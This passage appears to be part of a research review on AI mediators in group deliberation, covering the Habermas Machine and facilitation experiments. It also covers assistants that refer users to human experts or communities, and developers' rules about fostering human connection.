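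In *Rehearsal* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues tested a tool that let people practise a conflict with a simulated person, trying different replies to see how each might turn out. The researchers then put 40 participants into a conflict with an actor, without AI help. Compared with participants who had only read about conflict resolution, those who had practised with the tool used about 67% fewer competitive tactics that escalate a dispute and about twice as many cooperative ones. The trial was small and didn't measure whether timid people became willing to start an argument.

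Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza found in 2014 that people who made a small gesture of support for a charitable cause in private were more likely to give real help later than people who made it in public. The private gesture reminded people of what they valued, whereas those who made a public one had already made themselves look good. If complaints work the same way, telling an assistant about the rota might make Ana more likely to raise it at work. But criticising a manager may be much riskier than supporting a charity.

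The participants in Shaikh and colleagues' trial also had an actor waiting for them in the next stage, whereas a nurse who practises at home still has to decide for herself whether to go and see the consultant.

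## AI mediators in group discussion

An assistant can also help people who are still talking to each other, by suggesting replies, prompting quiet members to speak, or writing a statement that the whole group can accept. This could keep people who disagree in the same conversation, where they can find each other's mistakes. But a group can get along better without becoming more accurate, and most trials have measured agreement or satisfaction rather than accuracy.

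### Who stays in the room

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions*, tested whether AI-suggested messages affect who talks to whom. The latest version of their study covers 711 people in the US in 80 online sessions. In each session, a handful of strangers split into small chat rooms to discuss a political question that divided them. After three minutes, they could look at the other rooms' conversations and then stay, move or open a new room. They did this four times.

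In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that people could send with one click, edit or ignore. Individual suggestions were based on the user's own stance, and the model's instructions were to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". Relational suggestions were also based on what the others in the room thought, and the instructions were to express the user's view while acknowledging other people's points, finding common ground or sounding cooperative.

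The researchers measured segregation by treating any two people in the same room as connected and calculating how closely the opinions of connected people matched. The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose three people who strongly support a policy and three who strongly oppose it are split into two rooms of three. If each side has its own room, the score is 1. If one supporter and one opponent swap places, each room has one pair who agree and two pairs who disagree, so the score drops to (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

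With relational suggestions, the score fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds, about a tenth of the drop in this example. Without help, it stayed level or rose slightly, and individual suggestions made no significant difference. About a third of people changed rooms after each round regardless of the help they had, so the suggestions affected who ended up together rather than how often people moved.

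People wrote most of their messages themselves. They took 37% from the AI in the relational sessions and 45% in the individual ones, and sent nearly all of these unedited. The effect probably came from tone. Without help, people's messages became less positive the more their roommates disagreed with them, and relational suggestions almost removed this tendency. But the researchers didn't vary tone separately, so this explanation is less certain than the main result.

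In 2026 Huq and colleagues added 20 sessions in which people saw the same relational advice on screen but got no suggested messages. Participants' messages became more positive, but only about a quarter as much as with the AI. Segregation did not measurably change, but the margin of error would allow a change of about 0.1 over four rounds, so the experiment can't rule out a smaller effect. Perhaps people agree with such advice but find it too much effort to follow in a fast-moving chat. A suggested message saves that effort and puts the advice into words that fit the conversation. The experiment can't show which of these advantages matters.

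The first version of the study, from October 2025, did not include the instructions. Its summary said that individual suggestions lead people to segregate into like-minded groups, although the segregation score had not changed significantly. The latest version more cautiously reports that individual suggestions led people to send more messages and widened the gap between the rooms' average opinions, but had no effect on segregation comparable to that of relational suggestions. Since the prompt called for firmness over compromise, even these findings may not apply to ordinary assistants.

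More mixed rooms give people more chances to hear an objection, but the study can't show whether they took it seriously. Participants updated their stance in only about 6% of cases, and the topics were matters of opinion, so there were no mistakes to count. People who send AI suggestions unedited may also acknowledge an objection they have barely thought about.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

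*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for a statement a whole group can endorse, whereas the people in those chat rooms didn't have to agree on anything. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, called the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

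About five people each write privately what they think about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model turns their paragraphs into 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predictions to pick one. The system repeats this to produce several statements, which the people then rank themselves, and the same rule picks the winner. Each person writes a private critique of the winner, the system produces revised statements, and the people rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the top revised one. A question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other directly.

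The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. This keeps similar statements from splitting the vote, which matters because one model writes all the statements and some may be nearly identical. Suppose three of the five people prefer any of three near-copies to a rival statement, but each has a different favourite copy, and the other two people prefer the rival. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with two votes against one for each copy. In head-to-head comparisons, every copy beats the rival three votes to two.

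The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers compared the AI with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. However, the mediators were not professionals, and this test left out the critiques. The AI's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

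Groups were less divided afterwards. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together. Opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain more of the effect than the AI does.

### What happens to a lone objection

Suppose four nurses who trust the dosing chart use the machine with Ben, who doubts it. One draft says the chart works well, and another says it may be wrong because the bottles have changed. From what the nurses wrote, the machine would probably predict that the first draft would win four votes to one. Ben can then write a critique, and a revised draft may mention the bottles. If it does, the nurses learn his reason and one of them can read a label. But another revised draft might say only that the chart works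 well and deserves regular review. The machine picks the draft it expects people to rank higher, so being correct helps a draft only if people already recognise that it is correct.

Tessler and colleagues found that critiques shifted the statements toward the minority view. On average, 29% of a group held that view, and it had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But these weights measure only where a statement falls between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, so a vague concession could raise the minority's weight as much as a specific reason could. Outside raters saw no significant difference between AI and human statements in whether they included the minority's view.

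Although the minority got extra space in the text, people's own opinions moved more often toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. That is fine if the majority was right, but we can't tell from the experiments whether it was.

### Later versions and critics

The researchers repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population and got similar results. The assembly met for three weekly sessions but skipped the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. The machine doesn't check facts either, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

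No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators, and good evidence from real political decisions is also lacking. Two papers instead consider how the idea could develop. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) examines whether a mediator could serve very large groups without sacrificing serious discussion or equal influence. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take people so much time. That would save effort, but if Ben's representative explains the bottles to Ana's representative, the explanation still has to be passed on to Ana.

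Several critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be organised to produce agreement. Palomo Hernández argued the same year that choosing what the system maximises means choosing what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warned that treating politics as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues more mildly that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion.

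Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of what they still disagree about. Such a statement would be more useful than a compromise for finding mistakes, provided it gives the dissenters' reasons. *Habermolt* explains that Pol.is, an older online tool, has people vote on opinions and then groups together those who voted alike, so that everyone can see where they disagree. Pol.is avoids the problem because it doesn't look for a single statement.

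### Do groups with a mediator get the right answer?

To measure accuracy, researchers need a question with a right answer. Psychologists often use a task called a hidden profile, which resembles the situation on Ana's ward. Each member of a group knows some facts that the others don't, and the best option becomes clear only when the members combine what they know.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each person's own facts favoured Myloria, but all the facts together favoured Eldoron. In some groups, GPT-4o, which had none of the facts, encouraged everyone to share what they knew and kept track of the pros and cons. These groups were no more likely to choose Eldoron than groups without help, although they mentioned about three more facts. Everyone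 contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of those without it.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with 138 groups of three, each picking the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 followed the chat and sent a message only when it judged that one would help. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't told which candidate was best either. It worked equally well whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

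| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' first leanings | All toward the same wrong option | Each toward a different option |
| What counted as success | A majority chose the right option | All three chose the right option |
| Success without help | 31% | 32.6% |
| Success with AI | 23% (not a significant difference) | 56.5% |

The second result is encouraging, but part of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than better accuracy. A group counted as a failure even if two of its three members chose the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the AI. The groups also started in an easier position, because one member already leaned toward the right candidate. The nurses on Ana's ward all share the same error, so they are more like the groups choosing a city. The newer model and its devil's advocate may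 also have helped, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

In the city experiment, 63% of groups with the AI would have chosen Eldoron if they had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, but only 23% did. Among groups without help, 60% would have and 31% did. Many groups had therefore heard enough to correct their mistake but stuck with it anyway. The groups' choices were more closely related to what they had said about Myloria, their early favourite, than about Eldoron. An assistant that only gets people to share more facts may not be enough to correct such mistakes.

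### When the AI passes on an objection

People may also keep quiet because speaking up is risky. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, and the instructions steered the two sides toward different choices. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, juniors could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own, so the seniors couldn't tell that the objections came from a person.

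The AI disguised the juniors' objections to protect them, but this made the juniors feel less safe disagreeing. On a seven-point scale, they rated how safe they felt at an average of 3.17 when the AI passed on their objections, compared with 4.25 without AI. Some seniors had dismissed the messages because they came from an AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. The juniors then watched the group brush aside their arguments. They also had to wait for the AI's turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

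Juniors were more satisfied when the AI posted only its own counterarguments, and one senior welcomed its reminder to consider another option. But group decisions still matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and the tasks had no right answer, so the trial can't show whether the groups should have listened to the objections. It does suggest that removing a critic's name can lead a group to ignore the objection. The other nurses believed Ana about the bottles because they knew her, and they might have ignored the same warning from a chatbot.

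### Feeling heard

People can also like a mediator for a benefit it doesn't provide. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, discuss how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of their two studies, AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high. Most people still preferred having one, often because they felt it included everybody. But participation was about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages.

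The facilitators also seem to have influenced where the money went. Groups with a facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women a share up to 5.5 percentage points smaller than groups without one did. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. Nobody can say whether the resulting split was better or worse, but people who felt well served by the discussion had little reason to look for this effect.

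AI participants can still bring out ideas that people would otherwise keep to themselves. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students held online discussions over four days. Without AI, 63% of the students received no reply. With AI participants, that fell to between 21% and 27%, though some of the replies presumably came from the AI, and the students' own contributions covered a wider range of ideas. This could help new information surface, though someone would still need to check whether it is true.

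No published trial of this kind seems to have checked whether participants stayed in touch after a mediated discussion. Alsobay and colleagues did ask whether people would rather repeat the task with the same group or a new one, and between 77% and 80% chose the same group, whatever help they had received. Tessler and colleagues accept that mediating in private may deprive people of the chance to get to know each other. If the ward used the Habermas Machine, the nurses might get a correct statement about the bottles and still not know that Ben is the person to ask next time.

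## Assistants that send people to other people

An assistant that answers Ana's question about a dose could also give her Ben's name. She would then know whom to ask next time, and Ben would find out what people on the ward are unsure about. Most assistants aren't built to do this. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a 2026 review, points out that the standard chat format has a single role for the human, and that developers train models to respond well to that person. But some systems refer users to a person, a community or a named source, and researchers have tested a few of them.

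### Ten minutes before opening the hatch

Suppose workers at a paint factory must wait ten minutes after switching off a mixer before opening its hatch. Sam, who started last month, asks the company's assistant why. It replies, in line with the safety manual, that the fan needs ten minutes to clear the solvent vapour, and Sam is satisfied.

Now suppose the assistant gives the same answer but adds that Ingrid, an engineer in another building, wrote the rule. Sam writes to ask her whether the rule applies to small batches. She asks which mixer he uses. He says the new one by the loading door, and mentions that people there often open the hatch after five minutes because the next batch is waiting.

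Ingrid had worked out the ten-minute rule for the old mixers. Nobody had told her about the new mixer or that people were ignoring the rule. She measures the vapour, finds that the new mixer needs twenty minutes, and changes the rule. Sam could have told the assistant about the new mixer, but he didn't know it mattered.

A better assistant might have asked Sam which mixer he used and forwarded his reply. It could also send Ingrid a monthly list of questions about her rules, which would take less of her time. But she wouldn't have learned about the new mixer from a list that only showed people asking "why ten minutes?"

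### Finding the colleague who knows

To name Ingrid, an assistant needs a record of who knows what. *LLM-Powered Knowledge Graphs for Enterprise Intelligence and Analytics* (2025) describes a workplace system that links people to their skills, projects and meetings. If an employee asks whom to consult about influencer marketing, the system picks out the relevant skills, finds the people linked to them, and uses a language model to rank those people. Its developers were still testing it. Universities have similar tools. *Comparing Retrieval Methods for Academic Advisor Discovery* (2026) describes WISER, which links researchers to Wikipedia topics, and AMiner, which collects their profiles from the web.

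*Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) tested whether language models could estimate people's knowledge from their messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers compared the estimates with people's own ratings of how well they knew particular terms. They call the work a first step and say several gaps must be closed before workplaces could use it. An expert who rarely writes messages would also be hard to find this way.

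Aardvark, an older service that Google bought in 2010 and later closed, showed that people will answer questions a machine sends them. It sent each question to people in the asker's extended network who seemed likely to know the answer. Damon Horowitz and Sepandar Kamvar reported in 2010 that 87.7% of questions got at least one answer, and 57.2% got one within ten minutes. These figures don't measure how often the answers corrected a mistake.

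All these systems look for people connected to the question's subject. On Ana's ward, a search for experts on the dosing chart might turn up the nurse who printed it, who has the dose wrong like everyone else. The person with the missing fact might be a buyer whose messages mention suppliers but never doses. So expert finders help most when people already know roughly what they are missing.

### Introducing strangers

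Ana heard about the bottles without asking, so introductions may be a better way to reproduce what happened at lunch. Ghassemi and Alhanai (2024), in *Machine-arranged Interactions Improve Institutional Belonging and Cohesion*, studied a simple version without an AI assistant. In 2018–19, a platform called Connect randomly paired University of Virginia students who didn't know each other and emailed each pair a suggested topic and place to meet. The researchers note that students who choose for themselves almost always pick people like them.

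Students who received introductions reported a 4.5% stronger sense of belonging than those who didn't, and 3.9% more positive views of various social groups. The researchers randomly put some students on a waiting list, but those who joined it in the autumn got introductions in the spring, which weakens the comparison. Of the 417 students who received introductions, 184 never went to a meeting, even though they would have received $10 for each one.

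LinkedIn's trials showed that a recommender can change whom people connect with. *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks* (Baten, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) tested one that chose people for their ideas. Participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe, then read the ideas of two people they followed and added more. After each of five rounds, they chose two of six people to follow next. Some participants got recommendations from SocialMuse, which predicted how many new ideas each of the 15 possible pairs would inspire.

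Recommending the most original person to everyone can backfire, because people who read the same ideas tend to come up with similar ones. SocialMuse makes recommendations that take this into account. Groups of 18 that received them produced about nine more distinct ideas per round than groups that didn't, and spread their attention more evenly over the six people whose ideas they could read. But the researchers had recorded those ideas in advance, so the recommendations didn't lead anyone to meet. The ideas, such as unusual uses for a shoe, also didn't have to be true.

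### Prompting people to ask

Some assistants prompt users to contact someone they already know. The Christensen Institute, a US think tank, has studied this in chatbots that advise students on college and careers. Julia Freeland Fisher, its director of education research, warns in *The Paradox of Help in the AI Age* (2025) that AI could shrink people's networks "from the outside in", though she considers this far from inevitable. A chatbot can easily seem more helpful than an acquaintance, so users may stop asking acquaintances first.

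The Christensen Institute (2025) interviewed people at 30 student guidance organisations and technology companies. Only eight organisations consistently tracked whether students were getting to know people who could help them. But many students have little human help to lose, since the average American high school has one counsellor for every 385 students.

The report describes some designs that favour human contact. An assistant called Axio might remind a bored student that he hasn't spoken to his mother for two months and that they both love backgammon. Its maker says it may stop chatting to a student who is neglecting other people. Uprooted Academy asks students to name up to five supporters, and every two weeks it updates those supporters on the student's progress and needs. They can offer help without being asked, as Ben did.

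The institute later helped ten platforms build and test such features. Christensen Institute's *Prosocial Possibilities* reports the results, some of which are below.

| Platform | Feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uprooted Academy | Asks supporters what they can help with | All of them answered within 48 hours |
| Overgrad | Directory of former students | 75% of students preferred an introduction through a counsellor to contacting a stranger |
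| FutureFit AI | AI coach that helps jobseekers use their contacts | 90% reached the stage of writing a message |
| REACH Pathways | Exercises on mapping and using one's network | 92% felt more confident about asking for help |
| Roadtrip Nation | Practice career conversations with an AI | Confidence in booking a real one rose by 6.7 percentage points |

These pilots were small, and most of the results concern preferences or confidence, not conversations that took place. Fisher's article in Work Shift reports that most users of Goldi, a networking coach made by Climb Together, felt much more confident afterwards, but far fewer went on to have a career conversation. When a job-training programme that required participants to expand their networks used Goldi, participants contacted people 36.6% more often. The requirement may explain much of that rise.

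A larger pilot is under way at WGU Labs, the research arm of a big American online university. Fisher (2026), in *Can high-tech scale high-touch?*, reports that the pilot's career chatbots now prompt students to ask people they know for advice, but she gives no results yet. In a survey before the pilot, 81% of students said they would rather handle things alone, and 19% knew nobody in the field they wanted to enter, so would need an introduction rather than a prompt.

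None of these reports compares prompting users before the AI answers with prompting them afterwards. Someone who already has an answer has less reason to contact a colleague. But holding back the answer would annoy people who need it quickly, and could be dangerous if Ana were asking about a dose.

### Returning answers to the public

An assistant could also help restore what Stack Overflow lost. After solving Leo's date problem, it could draft a short public question and answer. Leo would remove anything private, confirm that the solution worked, and post it where strangers could correct it. Stack Overflow has long let people answer their own questions, but it banned AI-written answers in December 2022, so this post might have to go elsewhere.

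OpenAI tried something cruder in 2025, when it let ChatGPT users who created a link to a conversation tick a box so that search engines could find it. That July, Fast Company reported that Google was listing nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some with intimate personal details. OpenAI removed the option within days because it made accidental sharing too easy. The episode showed the danger of publishing whole conversations but didn't test whether short, edited posts would help anyone.

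It may be simpler to send the user to an existing community. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argues that someone who gets a medical answer from a chatbot, even a correct one, misses the chance to find a forum of people with similar problems. InScribe, a student community platform, piloted a feature at two colleges that lets students follow each other's posts. In the pilot, 85.4% of students felt they belonged at their college, but only 62.5% felt directly connected to other students. That gap is a reason such a feature might be useful, but the figures don't show whether it worked.

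### "No answers from nowhere"

An assistant can also tell users where an answer comes from without putting them in touch with anyone. In his *Atlantic* article *AI Is Not Your Friend*, Caulfield (2025) proposes the rule "no answers from nowhere". He wants chatbots to give no opinions of their own and to show what identifiable people think and where they agree or disagree. A chatbot asked about a business plan might explain what investors would probably object to, link to their published reasoning, and add cases in which investors were wrong. A chatbot asked about a haiku might describe how different poetic traditions would judge it.

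Caulfield compares this to a map, which shows drivers the whole area, while turn-by-turn directions show only the next step. Early chatbots couldn't work this way because they couldn't trace their answers to sources. Newer ones can search the web and link to what they find.

On Ana's ward, such an assistant might report that the chart gives one dose and a pharmacy notice gives half as much. Ana would see the conflict and know which department to call. Naming the sources would also help her notice when five web pages repeat one person's claim. Like the local aggregators in Acemoglu and Lin's model, this design keeps track of which group knows about what.

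But the assistant has to name the right source, and the European broadcasters found sourcing problems in 31% of answers in 2025. Even when the source is right, few users may follow the link. A list of opinions can also make a mistaken one look credible, so the assistant would still have to say when the evidence settles a question. Caulfield bases his proposal on his own work with prompts, not on a trial of whether users make fewer mistakes.

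### What the developers' rules require

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbidding the assistant from engaging in any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" (OpenAI, 2025). If someone feels like giving up on their friends, for example, the assistant might suggest that they tell those friends how they feel or talk to someone else they trust. Neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override this section. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further guidance for teenagers in December 2025 and August 2026, which includes encouraging them to involve trusted adults when there is a serious risk.

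Anthropic's constitution for Claude, updated in January 2026, is broader. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", according to the news site Storyboard18. Anthropic also has a working referral system, though only for emergencies. A small AI model scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm so that users can be directed to human support.

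These rules mostly concern loneliness, distress and emotional attachment. The Model Spec also tells the assistant to recommend a professional, where appropriate, on medical, legal and financial matters. But an assistant could follow all these rules and still never mention Ingrid.

The evidence on whether models comply is limited in the same way. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to OpenAI, an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The tests included emotional reliance, but a percentage cut doesn't show how many such responses remain.

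Outside researchers have built tests too. *INTIMA* (2025) uses 368 prompts to test how models respond to users who treat them as companions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) checks ten models for behaviour such as undermining a user's other relationships or encouraging teenagers to keep secrets from their parents. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers conversations in which users seem lonely or in conflict with others. An assistant loses marks for presenting itself as a replacement for people, encouraging withdrawal or always taking the user's side, but it could still pass without ever suggesting that the user talk to someone.

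### What referrals cost

Suppose 1,000 people work at Ingrid's factory, and each asks the assistant about one of her rules once a year. If the assistant refers them all to her, she gets about four messages per working day, which take up an hour at 15 minutes each. If it refers only the one question in twenty that the manual doesn't answer, she gets about one a week. But the manual did answer Sam's question, so she would have missed the message that mattered most.

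Spreading questions among several experts would help, as SocialMuse spread attention. Employers may also fill any time that assistants save with more work. Five of the eight student advisers the Christensen Institute interviewed had taken on more students since their organisations adopted chatbots. Georgia State University instead used extra revenue from students who stayed enrolled to hire more staff, and says that one-to-one appointments with career counsellors rose by 400%.

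Referrals can create privacy problems for both the expert and the person asking. An expert finder may have to read employees' messages to work out what they know, and a referral can reveal who asked. Sam might not want an engineer to know that his team opens the hatch early. Georgia State found that some students told its chatbot about depression they hadn't mentioned to their roommates or families. They might stop confiding in it if they thought it would pass this on. OpenAI's rules let its assistant give out business contact details, but not private ones such as home addresses.

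Matching people by similarity is another risk. It makes a first conversation easier, but it can also introduce people to others like those they already know, such as nurses to more nurses. WGU Labs has built a tool that groups students partly by background.

A company that earns more when people keep chatting has a reason not to send them elsewhere. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. But in March 2026 it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in ChatGPT's replies. Such teasers could keep people chatting whether or not they were meant to.

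In *High-tech, high-touch, high-stakes*, Fisher (2026) describes a proposal for a certification body that would press general assistants to connect students with people. She warns that this could undercut the smaller platforms already trying to do so, because students often go straight to ChatGPT or Claude. An employer like Ingrid's company has a clearer reason to want referrals, because it pays for its assistant whether or not Sam keeps chatting and also has to pay if someone breathes in the vapour.
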